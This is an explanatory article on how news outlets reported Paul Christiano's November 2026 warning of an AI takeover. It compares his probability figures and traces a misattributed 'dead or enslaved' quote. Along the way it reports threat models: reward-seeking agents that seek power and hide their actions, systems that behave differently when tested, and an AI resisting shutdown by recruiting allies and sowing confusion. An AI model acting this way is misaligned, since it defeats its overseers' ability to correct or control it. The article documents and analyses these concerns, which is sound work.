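# Media coverage of Paul Christiano's November 2026 warning of an AI takeover

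## Who is Paul Christiano, and what did he say in November 2026?

Paul Christiano is an American researcher in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. On three evenings in November 2026 he lectured in Toronto on the dangers of advanced AI, and a few days later he discussed them on a podcast. He said there was a high risk of an "AI takeover" within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would hold power that no person or government could take back. Two months earlier he had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the maker of ChatGPT, and headline writers emphasized this role.

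News outlets in several countries and languages reported the warning, but they gave different probabilities and dates, and sometimes attributed it to a different speaker. This is partly because Christiano gave several figures. Each was for a particular event over a particular period (its time horizon), and some applied only under a condition, such as developers racing ahead as fast as they can. Leaving out the event, time horizon or condition changes what a figure means.

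### Career and current posts

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement of his appointment. His best-known work from those years is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and a second model learns from the ratings to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

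At a press briefing in October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, the host of the Toronto lectures, said that RLHF had made the public release of chatbots possible and had given OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. Josh Scott (2026) reported the remark in *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, for the Canadian technology site BetaKit. The technique has a weakness that is relevant to the November warning. A system trained this way learns to get a high score, which is not the same as having the goal of helping. In Toronto, Hinton and Christiano both called RLHF a temporary fix, according to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, an article for Forbes Australia.

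Accounts of Christiano's role in inventing RLHF vary slightly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, wrote that Christiano invented it, but said at the start of the recording that Christiano "helped invent" it. The OpenAI Foundation credited him with foundational work on the technique, which fits "helped invent" better.

Christiano is also the founder and executive director of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. He leads its "white-box" analysis of neural networks, which studies what happens inside a network instead of only its outputs. He was technical director of the US AI Safety Institute, where he built up the government's capacity to evaluate AI models, according to his biography in the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, the organisers' programme for the event. The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation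 (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the US Department of Commerce. Christiano remains a senior technical adviser there, but because of his OpenAI post he recuses himself from everything that concerns OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

Christiano's OpenAI appointment dates from September 2026. He is a full member of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a charitable organisation, and a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. The Foundation controls the company and holds a large equity stake in it. Christiano also sits on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs and which oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI, including the company.

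Journalists did not always distinguish between these posts. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) lists Christiano as a director of both boards and refers to his CAISI job in the past tense. Patel introduced him as a former head of the AI Safety Institute, a more senior title than technical director. Field labelled his quotations "formerly of OpenAI" and did not mention the September appointment, so readers of that article would have taken him for a former employee with no current role. Scott's BetaKit article *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) gave the fullest and most accurate list in the press: senior technical adviser at CAISI, head of the Alignment Research Center, and member of the Foundation's board and of the safety committee.

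### The Hinton Lectures and their host

The Hinton Lectures are an annual series of public talks on AI safety in Toronto. The AI Safety Foundation, which Hinton co-founded, runs them over three consecutive evenings, each with a lecture and a moderated conversation. The 2026 lectures took place from Monday 9 to Wednesday 11 November at the John W. H. Bassett Theatre, in the Metro Toronto Convention Centre, before a paying audience and others online. Christiano gave all three lectures, the first on alignment, the second on human control over AI that improves itself, and the third on governance. The organisers put recordings of all three on YouTube, so reporters who had not attended could still check quotations.

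Reports disagreed on even simple facts about the event. Scott, reporting the organisers' announcement, called it the third annual edition, while the Canadian journalist Paul Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, called it the second and Field called it the first. Third is most likely correct, since it comes from the announcement. Gibbs (2026), in the Newsweek article *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, placed the opening lecture on Tuesday, but it took place on Monday. Wells gave the right day in his text but the wrong one in the line under his headline.

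Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist who has worked at the University of Toronto and at Google. Journalists call him a "godfather of AI" because he spent decades working on artificial neural networks, the layered systems of adjustable connections that make up nearly all current AI. The "godfathers" usually include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, with whom he shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He also won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

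Hinton hosted the 2026 lectures, but the claim about three years came from Christiano. Hinton introduced him on the first night and joined the moderator, Sínead Bovell, for a conversation on the last. His introduction also included a warning. Field reported that Hinton told the audience he and his peers had always assumed it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people. He now thinks that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, is closer than he had believed, and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He compared the problem to asking a five-year-old to supervise a tough adult.

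### September and October: the first figures

Christiano began giving public estimates of AI risk when he was appointed to the OpenAI board. On 9 September, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a "meaningful risk" that people would catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI "in the very near term". He added that neither OpenAI nor the industry as a whole was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

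He gave two reasons. The first was that AI may soon automate AI research. Each improvement in the models would then yield more and better automated researchers, who would produce further improvements. If that loop is strong enough, he wrote, six months of it could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He was very unsure when full automation would arrive and thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. The second reason was that developers train AI agents by rewarding them for results, and an agent that seeks as much reward as possible may come to seek power, resist control and hide what it has done. Christiano expected that if developers built superintelligence without better alignment, people would lose control of it for good, and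 that most people could then die.

In a footnote, Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He called these "all-things-considered" estimates, so they are overall probabilities that allow for every course policy and development might take, including a slowdown. He wrote that the figures expressed his subjective beliefs and a rough sense of how big the problem was, and that he had no model that could give precise or stable estimates.

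A month later, at the October press briefing, Christiano gave a different time frame and described a different event. Scott quoted him as seeing "a real chance" that within six to 18 months people would be dealing with AI systems so capable that humanity would find it very hard to prevail if those systems chose to escape control or to fight. This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, which is separate from whether it would turn on people. Christiano gave no numerical probability for either.

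### The first lecture, 9 November

Wells printed the longest run of quotations from the opening night. Christiano began with what he called the most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He explained that in a takeover, AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots", as people now decide what happens on Earth. He said that anyone who wanted to stop them, whether an audience member or Donald Trump, would have as little effect as a private person trying to stop the US military.

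A takeover can meet this definition without anyone dying, so the probability of a takeover is not the probability of extinction. Christiano did think it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the transition, or soon after it if they could not keep the environment habitable. Even if everyone survived, he said, a takeover would more or less end human self-determination. In the same lecture, he also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, which makes the two probabilities easy to confuse.

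Christiano said that it was hard to put a number on the risk, but he gave one for a single scenario. If AI development goes on as fast as possible, he said, a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away*, an article for Gizmodo, reported the same remark with the same condition, that AI companies build as quickly as they can and nobody intervenes. Because the estimate depends on that condition, it was not Christiano's forecast of what will happen. Dellinger noted that Christiano did not expect companies such as OpenAI to build as fast as they can, and Wells noted that he hoped governments would lower the risk by slowing AI development. Christiano said that even with realistic policy responses the risk "remains exceptionally high", but he gave no percentage for that case.

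He then spoke of "meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months". He said the past three to six months had been extremely alarming to people who follow the field closely, and had brought roughly the kind of events one might expect shortly before a disaster. He immediately added that "much of the risk is further out", meaning later in the three years. Wells included this qualification, but Field and Dellinger both reported the six to 12 months without it.

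### The second and third lectures, 10 and 11 November

On the second night Christiano repeated the claim about three years nearly word for word, but the shorter period changed. Scott quoted him as seeing "material risk even within the next six to 18 months", while the night before he had said six to 12 months. In October Christiano had also used 18 months as his outer limit, but he was talking then about what AI systems would be able to do, rather than about a takeover as in the lecture.

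Most of Scott's report of that evening concerned the pace of AI progress. Christiano told the audience that the current pace cannot last forever but that there is no evidence of a slowdown in the next four years, and he thought another ten years of progress reasonably likely. He worried that progress would speed up. By his reckoning, AI systems had produced more mathematical advances in October than had been made in the previous decade, and he asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. He thought the two fields were alike in many ways. Machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power, but it attracts far more money and attention because the leading companies want to automate their own research.

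Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quoted other remarks by Christiano on how an AI system might resist a government that was trying to shut it down. The system could recruit human allies, set people with conflicting aims against each other, and leave the public unsure whether AI, the government or the technology companies had caused the trouble. Gibbs dated these remarks to Tuesday, the night of the second lecture. But she also dated the opening lecture to Tuesday, so he may have made them on the first night, which could be checked against the recordings.

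Gibbs's report on the Wednesday lecture gave no new probability of a takeover. Christiano said that AI systems can tell when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, so good conduct in a test is weak evidence of good conduct in use. According to Gibbs, he also said that AI could go from fairly moderate effects to "superhuman" within a few months, and that there was a reasonable chance that within a year or two developers would find progress risky enough to want to slow it. He feared that they would be unable to by then, so he favoured slowing it immediately.

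### The podcast of 16 November

The interview with Patel is the best evidence for Christiano's numbers, because Patel published a transcript. Christiano also came closest there to giving an up-to-date overall figure. He opened by saying that the danger had gone from hypothetical to "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months". Patel asked whether he meant a risk of AIs taking over or disempowering humanity in that time, and Christiano replied, "That's right." Patel then asked how large the risk was.

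He answered that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He said the figure would be "significantly more" than 10% if developers went full speed ahead, without precautions that would slow them down significantly. Since he treated racing ahead as a separate, worse case, the 10% must already allow for some chance that developers slow down, which makes it the same kind of figure as the overall estimates of September.

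He then gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" that superintelligence would arrive within one year "on the current development trajectory, if we do not slow". In his summary of the episode, Patel described this as a one-in-three chance of superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government". That goes further than Christiano's answer in the transcript, but not further than what he believes. Christiano later said that AI which could overthrow the government was plausibly three, six or 12 months away, and that this was plausible enough to make finding out an urgent priority. He offered this as a reason to investigate and attached no probability to it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quoted that passage at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

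Christiano stressed that he took part in the podcast as a private citizen and said he was not conveying the views of OpenAI's board, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), an article for The Next Web.

### The claims in order

| Date and occasion | Christiano's words | Event | Time horizon | Condition | Who published the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
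| 9 September, written statement | "all-things-considered risk of 4%" | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | None (overall probability) | Christiano |
| 9 September, written statement | "15% over the next three years" | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Three years | None (overall probability) | Christiano |
| October, press briefing | "a real chance" | AI exists that humanity would struggle to defeat | Six to 18 months | None in his words; Scott links it to the current pace of progress | Scott |
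| 9 November, first lecture | "a high risk of an AI takeover" | AI takeover | Three years | None | Wells |
| 9 November, first lecture | "something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | Three years | Development goes as fast as possible | Wells, Dellinger |
| 9 November, first lecture | "the risk remains exceptionally high" | AI takeover | Three years, from the context | Governments respond in realistic ways | Wells, Dellinger |
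| 9 November, first lecture | "meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months" | AI takeover | Six to 12 months | None; "much of the risk is further out" | Wells |
| 10 November, second lecture | "a high risk of an AI takeover" | AI takeover | Three years | None | Scott |
| 10 November, second lecture | "material risk even within the next six to 18 months" | AI takeover | Six to 18 months | None | Scott |
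| 16 November, podcast | "a pretty severe risk" | AI takeover | Six to 12 months | None | Patel |
| 16 November, podcast | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | AI takeover | One year | None (overall probability) | Patel |
| 16 November, podcast | "significantly more than a 10% risk" | AI takeover | One year | Developers go full speed ahead without precautions that slow them | Patel |
| 16 November, podcast | "maybe a 1/3 chance" | Superintelligence exists | One year | Development does not slow | Patel |

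### How the numbers fit together

Christiano probably did become more worried, given how he spoke in Toronto and on the podcast about the preceding weeks and months, but his words don't show by how many percentage points. The table's figures of 4% in September and 10% in November don't quite show that his estimate more than doubled in ten weeks, because "more like 10% than 1%" is a statement about order of magnitude. On a scale of multiples, the midpoint between 1% and 10% is about 3.2%, so the old estimate of 4% would already be nearer to 10%. On an ordinary scale, the midpoint is 5.5%, so 4% would be nearer to 1%.

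The three-year figures raise a similar problem, since the only overall one dates from September. The 15% and the coin flip can both be true at once. Suppose that there is a chance *f* that developers race ahead for the whole three years, and that the risk in that case is 50%. Call the risk in every other case *r*. Then:

overall risk = 0.5 × *f* + *r* × (1 − *f*)

If slowing down removed the danger, so that *r* were zero, an overall risk of 15% would mean a 30% chance of an all-out race. If *r* were 10%, the chance of a race would be 12.5%. Christiano published no such calculation, and his remark that the risk stays exceptionally high under realistic policies suggests that by November he would have put *r* well above zero, and perhaps the total above 15%. Because a conditional probability can be much higher than the overall one, a headline that gives 50% and leaves out the condition could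 overstate his September estimate more than threefold.

His remark that much of the risk is further out also fits the September figures. Of the 15 percentage points over three years, 4 fall in the first year and 11, nearly three quarters, in the second and third. It is therefore consistent to think that a takeover within months is a serious possibility but that, if one happens, it will more likely come later. "Six to 12 months" is also a loose expression. It could mean that the danger begins in six months, or that it covers a period whose end he did not want to fix exactly. His reply of "That's right" when Patel asked about a takeover "within the next 6-12 months" favours the second reading.

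The one-in-three chance of superintelligence is different from the "significantly more than a 10% risk" of a takeover, but the two are related. Both assume that developers do not slow down. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence first, the two figures imply that, once superintelligence existed, the chance of a takeover before the end of the year would be above 30%. This is consistent with Christiano's statement to Patel that people would "quite likely" find themselves unable to control the systems at some point during a rapid run-up to superintelligence.

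## Which outlets reported the warning, and where did they get their facts?

The press covered Christiano's warning in two waves. The Toronto lectures set off the larger one, which ran from 11 to 17 November 2026, and the podcast of 16 November set off a much smaller one over the next two days. The table below lists 13 articles from 12 outlets, in English, French, Polish, Spanish and Ukrainian. Seven are first-hand reports by writers who attended or watched a lecture or the podcast. Three are at least partly second-hand, because they take quotations from another outlet's article. The origin of the other three is uncertain.

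### First-hand reports of the lectures

The earliest article in the table is Gibbs's first one for Newsweek, which appeared at 8:19 a.m. Toronto time on Wednesday 11 November. Christiano had given two lectures by then, but Gibbs reported only the first. Her article is brief, with two quotations from the lecture and two from Christiano's September statement. Scott's BetaKit report on the second lecture followed six hours later. Scott had also been at the October press briefing, so he could compare Christiano's remarks on stage with those from a month earlier.

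On Thursday 12 November, Wells set out to quote from all three nights in his newsletter. His long quotations from the opening night are free to read, but his coverage of the later nights is only for paying subscribers. Gibbs's second article, published the same day, covered Christiano's remarks on how AI might resist a shutdown and why developers should slow down. Field's report for Forbes Australia came out on Saturday 14 November and gave Hinton's speech about as much space as Christiano's.

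None of these writers credited another outlet for the quotations. Small differences in wording suggest that they transcribed the speech separately, since someone copying from an article would normally keep its wording. Gibbs quotes Christiano on the time before something really bad "would happen", while Wells has "were to happen". Field quotes him on "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months", and Wells on "meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months". They could have transcribed the speech from the recordings without being in the theatre. Wells illustrated his article with a screenshot, and Field used photographs from the organisers.

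Dellinger, whose Gizmodo article appeared on Thursday afternoon, embedded the recording of the first lecture, so readers could check the quotations. He also added Christiano's September figures and posts on X by two other researchers, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. The link to Lifland's post ends in "utm_source=chatgpt.com", a tag that ChatGPT adds to links it supplies, so Dellinger or an editor probably found the post with ChatGPT's help. The tag is not evidence that ChatGPT wrote any of the article.

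Gizmodo gave the article two titles. The headline on the page was about an AI accident being the most likely thing to kill the audience. The title for search engines and social networks was "OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away", so people who saw only a shared link got a claim about timing instead.

### Reports of uncertain origin

Two foreign-language reports of the lectures are harder to trace. RT en Español, the Spanish-language service of the Russian state broadcaster, published *Directivo de OpenAI advierte que la IA podría convertirse pronto en una amenaza real* (2026) late on Wednesday evening, Toronto time. The article came out after Newsweek's and BetaKit's but well before Gizmodo's, so RT cannot have copied Gizmodo. Its summary says that AI systems may "attempt" to take control. Gibbs had likewise written that AI "may try to take over", whereas Christiano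 had spoken of a takeover that succeeds. RT may have used Newsweek, but one shared idea is weak evidence of that.

Maciej Gajewski of the Polish technology site Spider's Web covered the first lecture on 14 November, in *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026). He correctly placed the sentence about an AI accident in that lecture and quoted it with its first words, "I think". Dellinger had left those words out, so Gajewski did not get the sentence from Gizmodo alone. He also gave Christiano's explanation of what a takeover would be, which neither Gizmodo nor Newsweek had printed. He could have found it in Wells's newsletter or in the recording.

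### Second-hand reports

Three articles go back to Gizmodo. The French software developer site Developpez.com had published *Un membre du conseil d'administration d'OpenAI craint qu'une « prise de pouvoir »* by 16 November. Its summary closely follows Dellinger's Gizmodo article, introducing Christiano by the same two posts, then giving the risk within six to 12 months and the coin flip. Dellinger paraphrased the condition for the coin flip and began quoting at "we would be looking at", and the French version does the same. Its headline, about a takeover that is only "a matter of months" away, resembles the title Gizmodo gave search engines.

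The American technology site Futurism covered the lecture on 16 November. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, credited Gizmodo for the sentence about an AI accident and quoted it in Dellinger's shortened form. He must have had another source too, because he quoted more of the coin-flip remark than Dellinger had, starting from "My feeling is". That source may have been the recording, which he linked to. He took his headline from a sentence that he attributed to Christiano, although Dellinger had correctly credited it to Shlegeris.

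The following morning the Ukrainian news channel 24 Kanal published *Член ради директорів OpenAI каже, що вже за рік ми можемо опинитися в рабстві* (2026), which linked to Futurism as its source and repeated the misattribution. Wilkins had also made the smaller mistake of calling the lectures on AI safety an "AI ethics summit", and 24 Kanal copied this too, describing an event about AI ethics. The writer, Oleksandr Haidamashko, added background on OpenAI, such as the brief dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but nothing more from the lecture itself. The channel also published a Russian version, so the misattribution reached readers in a third language within about a day.

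### The podcast wave

Patel's transcript of 16 November made the podcast easier to quote accurately than the lectures. Constantin's report for The Next Web appeared the next day. She named and linked to the podcast, and mentioned the opening lecture as background. The article's web address contains "hinton-lectures" but not the podcast's name, so she may have begun it as a report on the Toronto lectures.

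The financial news site EconoTimes followed on 18 November with *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026), which combines a figure from the podcast with one from the lectures. The writer, Elias Mercer, named both events but no other outlet. He did not quote Christiano directly, so there are no quotations to compare with other articles and no good way to tell whether he had watched either event.

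Only these two articles in the table use the podcast. Other writers, including Zvi Mowshowitz, commented on it, but it may have seemed too similar to the previous week's lectures to count as news.

### The articles compared

Headlines from other languages are in translation, and an ellipsis marks a cut.

| Date in November | Writer or outlet, and country | Headline | First-hand or second-hand |
|---|---|---|---|
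| 11 | Gibbs, Newsweek, US | AI accident is most likely reason you will die, warns OpenAI board member | First-hand, first lecture |
| 11 | Scott, BetaKit, Canada | AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says | First-hand, second lecture |
| 12 | RT en Español, Russia | OpenAI executive warns that AI could soon become a real threat to humans | Uncertain; possibly from Newsweek |
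| 12 | Gibbs, Newsweek, US | Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments | First-hand, more than one lecture |
| 12 | Wells, own newsletter, Canada | Driverless | First-hand, all three lectures |
| 12 | Dellinger, Gizmodo, US | … an AI Accident Is the Most Likely Thing to Kill Them | First-hand, first lecture; also posts on X |
| 14 | Field, Forbes Australia, Australia | "Sock puppets": the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell … | First-hand, lectures |
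| 14 | Spider's Web, Poland | The man from OpenAI warns: we could die because of AI | Uncertain; not from Gizmodo alone |
| By 16 | Developpez.com, France | OpenAI board member fears AI "takeover" of society is only months away … | Second-hand, probably from Gizmodo |
| 16 | Wilkins, Futurism, US | OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year | Partly second-hand, from Gizmodo |
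| 17 | 24 Kanal, Ukraine | OpenAI board member says we could be enslaved or dead within a year | Second-hand, from Futurism |
| 17 | Constantin, The Next Web, Europe | OpenAI board member puts the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10% | First-hand, podcast |
| 18 | EconoTimes, online | … Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail to Take Proactive Steps | Uncertain; credits no outlet |

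Nine of the 13 headlines mention OpenAI and only one names Christiano, which suggests that editors saw his link to the company as the news.

Thirteen articles are too few to say what share of all coverage was second-hand or wrong. They are also not a random sample, because web searches favour large sites and miss most of what appears in print or on air. The table has no daily newspaper or news agency, and nothing in German, Italian, Portuguese, Chinese, Japanese or Arabic. The large British, Indian or American papers may still have reported the warning in articles that were not easy to find. The table doesn't show how many people read each article. It has nothing from after 18 November, perhaps because interest had faded or because later articles mentioned the warning only in passing.

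### Errors of date, place and picture

The AI Safety Foundation's programme gives the date, place and title of every lecture, so anyone can check the coverage against it. Writers could have used it to avoid several mistakes. Newsweek gave the wrong weekday, writers disagreed over whether this was the first, second or third series, and there were errors in captions and dates.

A photo caption in Gibbs's second article places Christiano at the Hinton Lectures on "October 11". The month is probably a mistake, since the last lecture was on 11 November. The caption can't refer to the October press briefing, because Scott had already reported on that on 8 October. The same article also links the words "Tuesday's lecture" to Gibbs's report on the opening night, which was Monday. She therefore seems to have dated the whole of Monday's lecture to Tuesday, in which case the remarks about AI sowing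 confusion probably come from the first lecture.

EconoTimes reported that the lectures ran from 9 to 13 November, which is two days too long. Those dates are a Monday and a Friday, so Mercer may have assumed that the series filled a working week. The picture above his article shows people listening to a lecture in Toronto, and its caption says it is AI-generated. The site regularly used AI-generated pictures, including one for a story about an earthquake in Indonesia. Wells, Dellinger and Wilkins used screenshots of the lectures. Constantin used a photograph of Christiano at a different lecture, at the University of California, Los Angeles, and her caption identified it correctly.

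Slips like these show how carefully a writer checked the details of the event, but they are a poor guide to whether the quotations are right. Wells made two such slips, yet his quotations from the first night are the fullest. EconoTimes had the wrong dates and an artificial picture but kept the condition attached to the coin flip. Wilkins made no error about the lecture's date because he didn't give one, but he made the most serious misattribution in the table.

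### Corrections and updates

None of the 13 articles is known to have carried a correction of a date, picture or quotation. Newsweek described Gibbs's first article as a developing story that would be updated, but the last recorded change came eight seconds after publication. Her second article added new material without correcting the day. Forbes Australia changed Field's article about two and a half hours after publishing it, but it still called the lectures "inaugural" in the text and two captions. Futurism had added no correction by 17 November, when 24 Kanal repeated its error. Editors sometimes change articles without a notice, so this record may be incomplete.

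### The September coverage

Christiano had been in the news two months earlier, when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September. He gave reporters a written statement to work from that day, and much of the foreign coverage translated it from American articles.

The next morning, the Chinese news portal ifeng.com carried two versions of the story. One, *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), came from the portal's own technology desk, which credited Business Insider. In the headline, OpenAI's new director warns that a loss of control would be catastrophic and that most people could die. The article itself is calmer and more detailed. It explains why Christiano thought AI research might soon speed up, lists what he wanted companies to do, and includes his statement that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Christiano had warned against building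 superintelligence without better alignment, but the Chinese literally reads "if we fail to build superintelligence under stronger alignment mechanisms", which a hasty reader could take to mean that the danger lies in not building it.

The other version, *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会* (2026), came from the technology site CNMO and called Christiano a "well-known AI doomer" in its headline. CNMO credited no other outlet, but its source was probably the American site TechCrunch. A Ukrainian article from 11 September, Dmytro Syzov's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026) for the site InternetUA, gives largely the same facts, including that Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, had not commented publicly on OpenAI's recent security incidents. Both articles also report that OpenAI did not answer a question about Kolter's views, which Syzov attributes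 to TechCrunch and CNMO only to "the media".

Syzov's article also looks like a machine translation that nobody checked closely. It calls Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, an "anthropology researcher". Christiano wrote that OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it "rises to the occasion", which the Ukrainian renders as "if OpenAI justifies the consequences". The headline calls Christiano a "well-known fighter against artificial intelligence", possibly an attempt to translate the English word "doomer".

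Coverage in Spanish and French took different angles. On 10 September, RT en Español led with possible deaths in *La mayoría de las personas podrían morir* ("Most people could die", 2026). By 11 September, a group of Latin American newspapers had published GDA's *Hay un "riesgo significativo de que la rápida aceleración de las capacidades* (2026). Its headline quotes the sentence about catastrophic loss of control but leaves out "irreversible" and "in the very near term". In France, Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) treated the appointment mainly as a story about OpenAI, which had brought in a prominent critic of fast AI development while its safety practices were under attack.

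The two Chinese articles and Syzov's leave out the percentages that Christiano's statement gave in a footnote, but several headlines in November included his numbers. The mistakes also changed with the source material. In September writers could copy from a page of text, and the clearest errors came from translating it. In November most worked from three evenings of speech, and they made mistakes about when he had spoken and, in Futurism's case, about which words were his.

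## Did Christiano say people could be "dead or enslaved" within a year?

Christiano almost certainly did not say this. Thephrase, and the 20% figure that came with it, are from a post on X by Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Dellinger quoted the post in his Gizmodo article of 12 November, a few paragraphs below Christiano's remarks from the first Toronto lecture. Four days later, Wilkins attributed the words to Christiano in Futurism and used them in his headline. 24 Kanal repeated the claim in Ukrainian and Russian on 17 November. Christiano did warn of an AI takeover within a year, and on the podcast he put the risk nearer 10% than 1%, so the headline is not far from his general message.

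### The evidence that Shlegeris wrote it

Shlegeris estimated the chance that, within a year, problems with AI misalignment would "prevent you from going about life normally". He called this "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)". He said it could happen because "you are dead or enslaved" or because of collateral damage, such as the release of bioweapons or the outbreak of major wars.

Dellinger named Shlegeris, gave his job and linked to the post. The wording also suggests a written source, because the sentence contains two sets of brackets and an "e.g.", which are common in posts and rare in speech. Wilkins's version matches it for about 40 words in a row, apart from punctuation and the spelling out of "percent". Reporters who transcribed Christiano's lecture separately differed by a word or two even in short passages, so such a long match suggests Wilkins copied a text.

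The link helps to date the post because each X post's identification number encodes the time of posting. Shlegeris's number corresponds to 4:43 p.m. Toronto time on Tuesday 10 November. According to the organisers' programme, Christiano had given his first lecture the evening before, although Gibbs dated it to the Tuesday. The same calculation gives the correct date, 9 September, for the X post with Christiano's September statement that Gibbs linked to. It also suggests that the link in Dellinger's article to another researcher's post is real. That link probably came from ChatGPT, which sometimes invents references, but an invented number would be unlikely to give a date two days before the article.

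That other post, by Eli Lifland, went up about two hours before Shlegeris's. According to Dellinger, Lifland was responding to new research suggesting that AI is dramatically speeding up its own development. This was probably a report published on 5 November by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report's main finding was that progress at Anthropic was running at roughly twice its earlier rate, and that the report had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. Shlegeris may have been responding to the same report, though the sentence Dellinger quoted does not mention it.

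None of the known first-hand reports of the lecture contains the sentence. Gibbs chose Christiano's remark about an AI accident for her headline, and Wells, who printed the longest quotations from that night, doesn't mention enslavement or 20%. This is weaker evidence than the link, because no reporter printed the whole lecture.

It is hard to believe that Christiano said the sentence on stage and Shlegeris repeated it on X without credit, because Shlegeris would have had to reproduce some 50 words of someone else's speech and present them as what "I think". It is still possible, and anyone can check the recording. Dellinger and Wilkins both pointed readers to the same video, which Mowshowitz (2026) listed in *AI #196* as the first day of the lectures.

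### How two speakers became one

Dellinger's article presented Christiano's statements separately from those of other researchers. He reported Christiano's coin flip and then his remark that the risk "remains exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. He then gave Christiano's September figures and noted that Christiano did not expect companies to build as fast as they can. He turned to other researchers only after that, first Lifland and then Shlegeris, who he said "went further".

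The summary under his headline was less careful. It said that an OpenAI board member thinks AI could kill everyone soon and that "Other researchers agree". The three men had made different claims. Christiano had spoken of a takeover, which people might survive. Lifland was "very worried" that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months, but Dellinger quoted no probability from him. Shlegeris gave a probability for a broader kind of disruption. Someone who read the summary and skimmed the rest could easily have mistaken these claims for one shared forecast.

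Wilkins quoted four remarks and attributed all of them to Christiano:

1. An AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Wilkins credited Gizmodo for this one.
2. Developing AI as quickly as possible would make a takeover "something like a coin flip". He gave no source for the quotation.
3. There is maybe a 20% chance that misalignment will end normal life within a year. This is Shlegeris's sentence, followed by the words "Christiano continued".
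4. The risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

In Gizmodo, the second and fourth remarks are next to each other, and Shlegeris's sentence comes four paragraphs later, so Wilkins or an editor must have moved it between them. Overlooking Shlegeris's name would not alone explain this. Perhaps someone copied the quotations into notes without the names and later arranged them to read like one speech, but that is a guess.

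The move also changed the meaning of the fourth remark, which was about the risk of a takeover within three years. In Futurism the remark follows the 20% figure, so Christiano seems to be saying that the risk of death or enslavement within one year would be high whatever governments did.

Wilkins had reasons to be suspicious. The Gizmodo article gave Christiano's own one-year estimate, which was 4% in September, a fifth of the figure in Futurism, but Wilkins left the September figures out. His article also seems inconsistent. He wrote in the first sentence that a coin toss may be the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so", but three paragraphs later he reported that Christiano put the chance of a wider set of harms in a single year at 20%. The coin flip applied only to development at full speed, over three years, and the opening sentence mentions neither limit.

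A quick search might have misled him, however, because Christiano had used a similar number before. Fortune (2023) quoted Christiano from the Bankless podcast as saying there was maybe "a 10 to 20% chance of A.I. takeover" in which many or most people die. He made that estimate more than three years before the lectures and put no one-year limit on it, but it would still have made "maybe 20 percent" sound like something Christiano would say.

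### What the 20% covers

Even with the right name attached, the headline would have been a poor summary of the sentence. Shlegeris's 20% covers every way in which misalignment might stop someone from living normally, including a war that leaves that person alive and free. The chance of being dead or enslaved is whatever remains after subtracting the cases of collateral damage alone:

chance of being dead or enslaved = 20% − chance of collateral damage only

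If collateral damage alone accounted for a quarter of the total, for example, the result would be 15%. Shlegeris gave no such breakdown in the sentence, so his estimate allows at most a 20% chance of death or enslavement. Wilkins kept "collateral damage" in the quotation but cut the ten words of examples that followed, without marking the cut, so readers of Futurism could not know that Shlegeris was thinking of bioweapons and wars.

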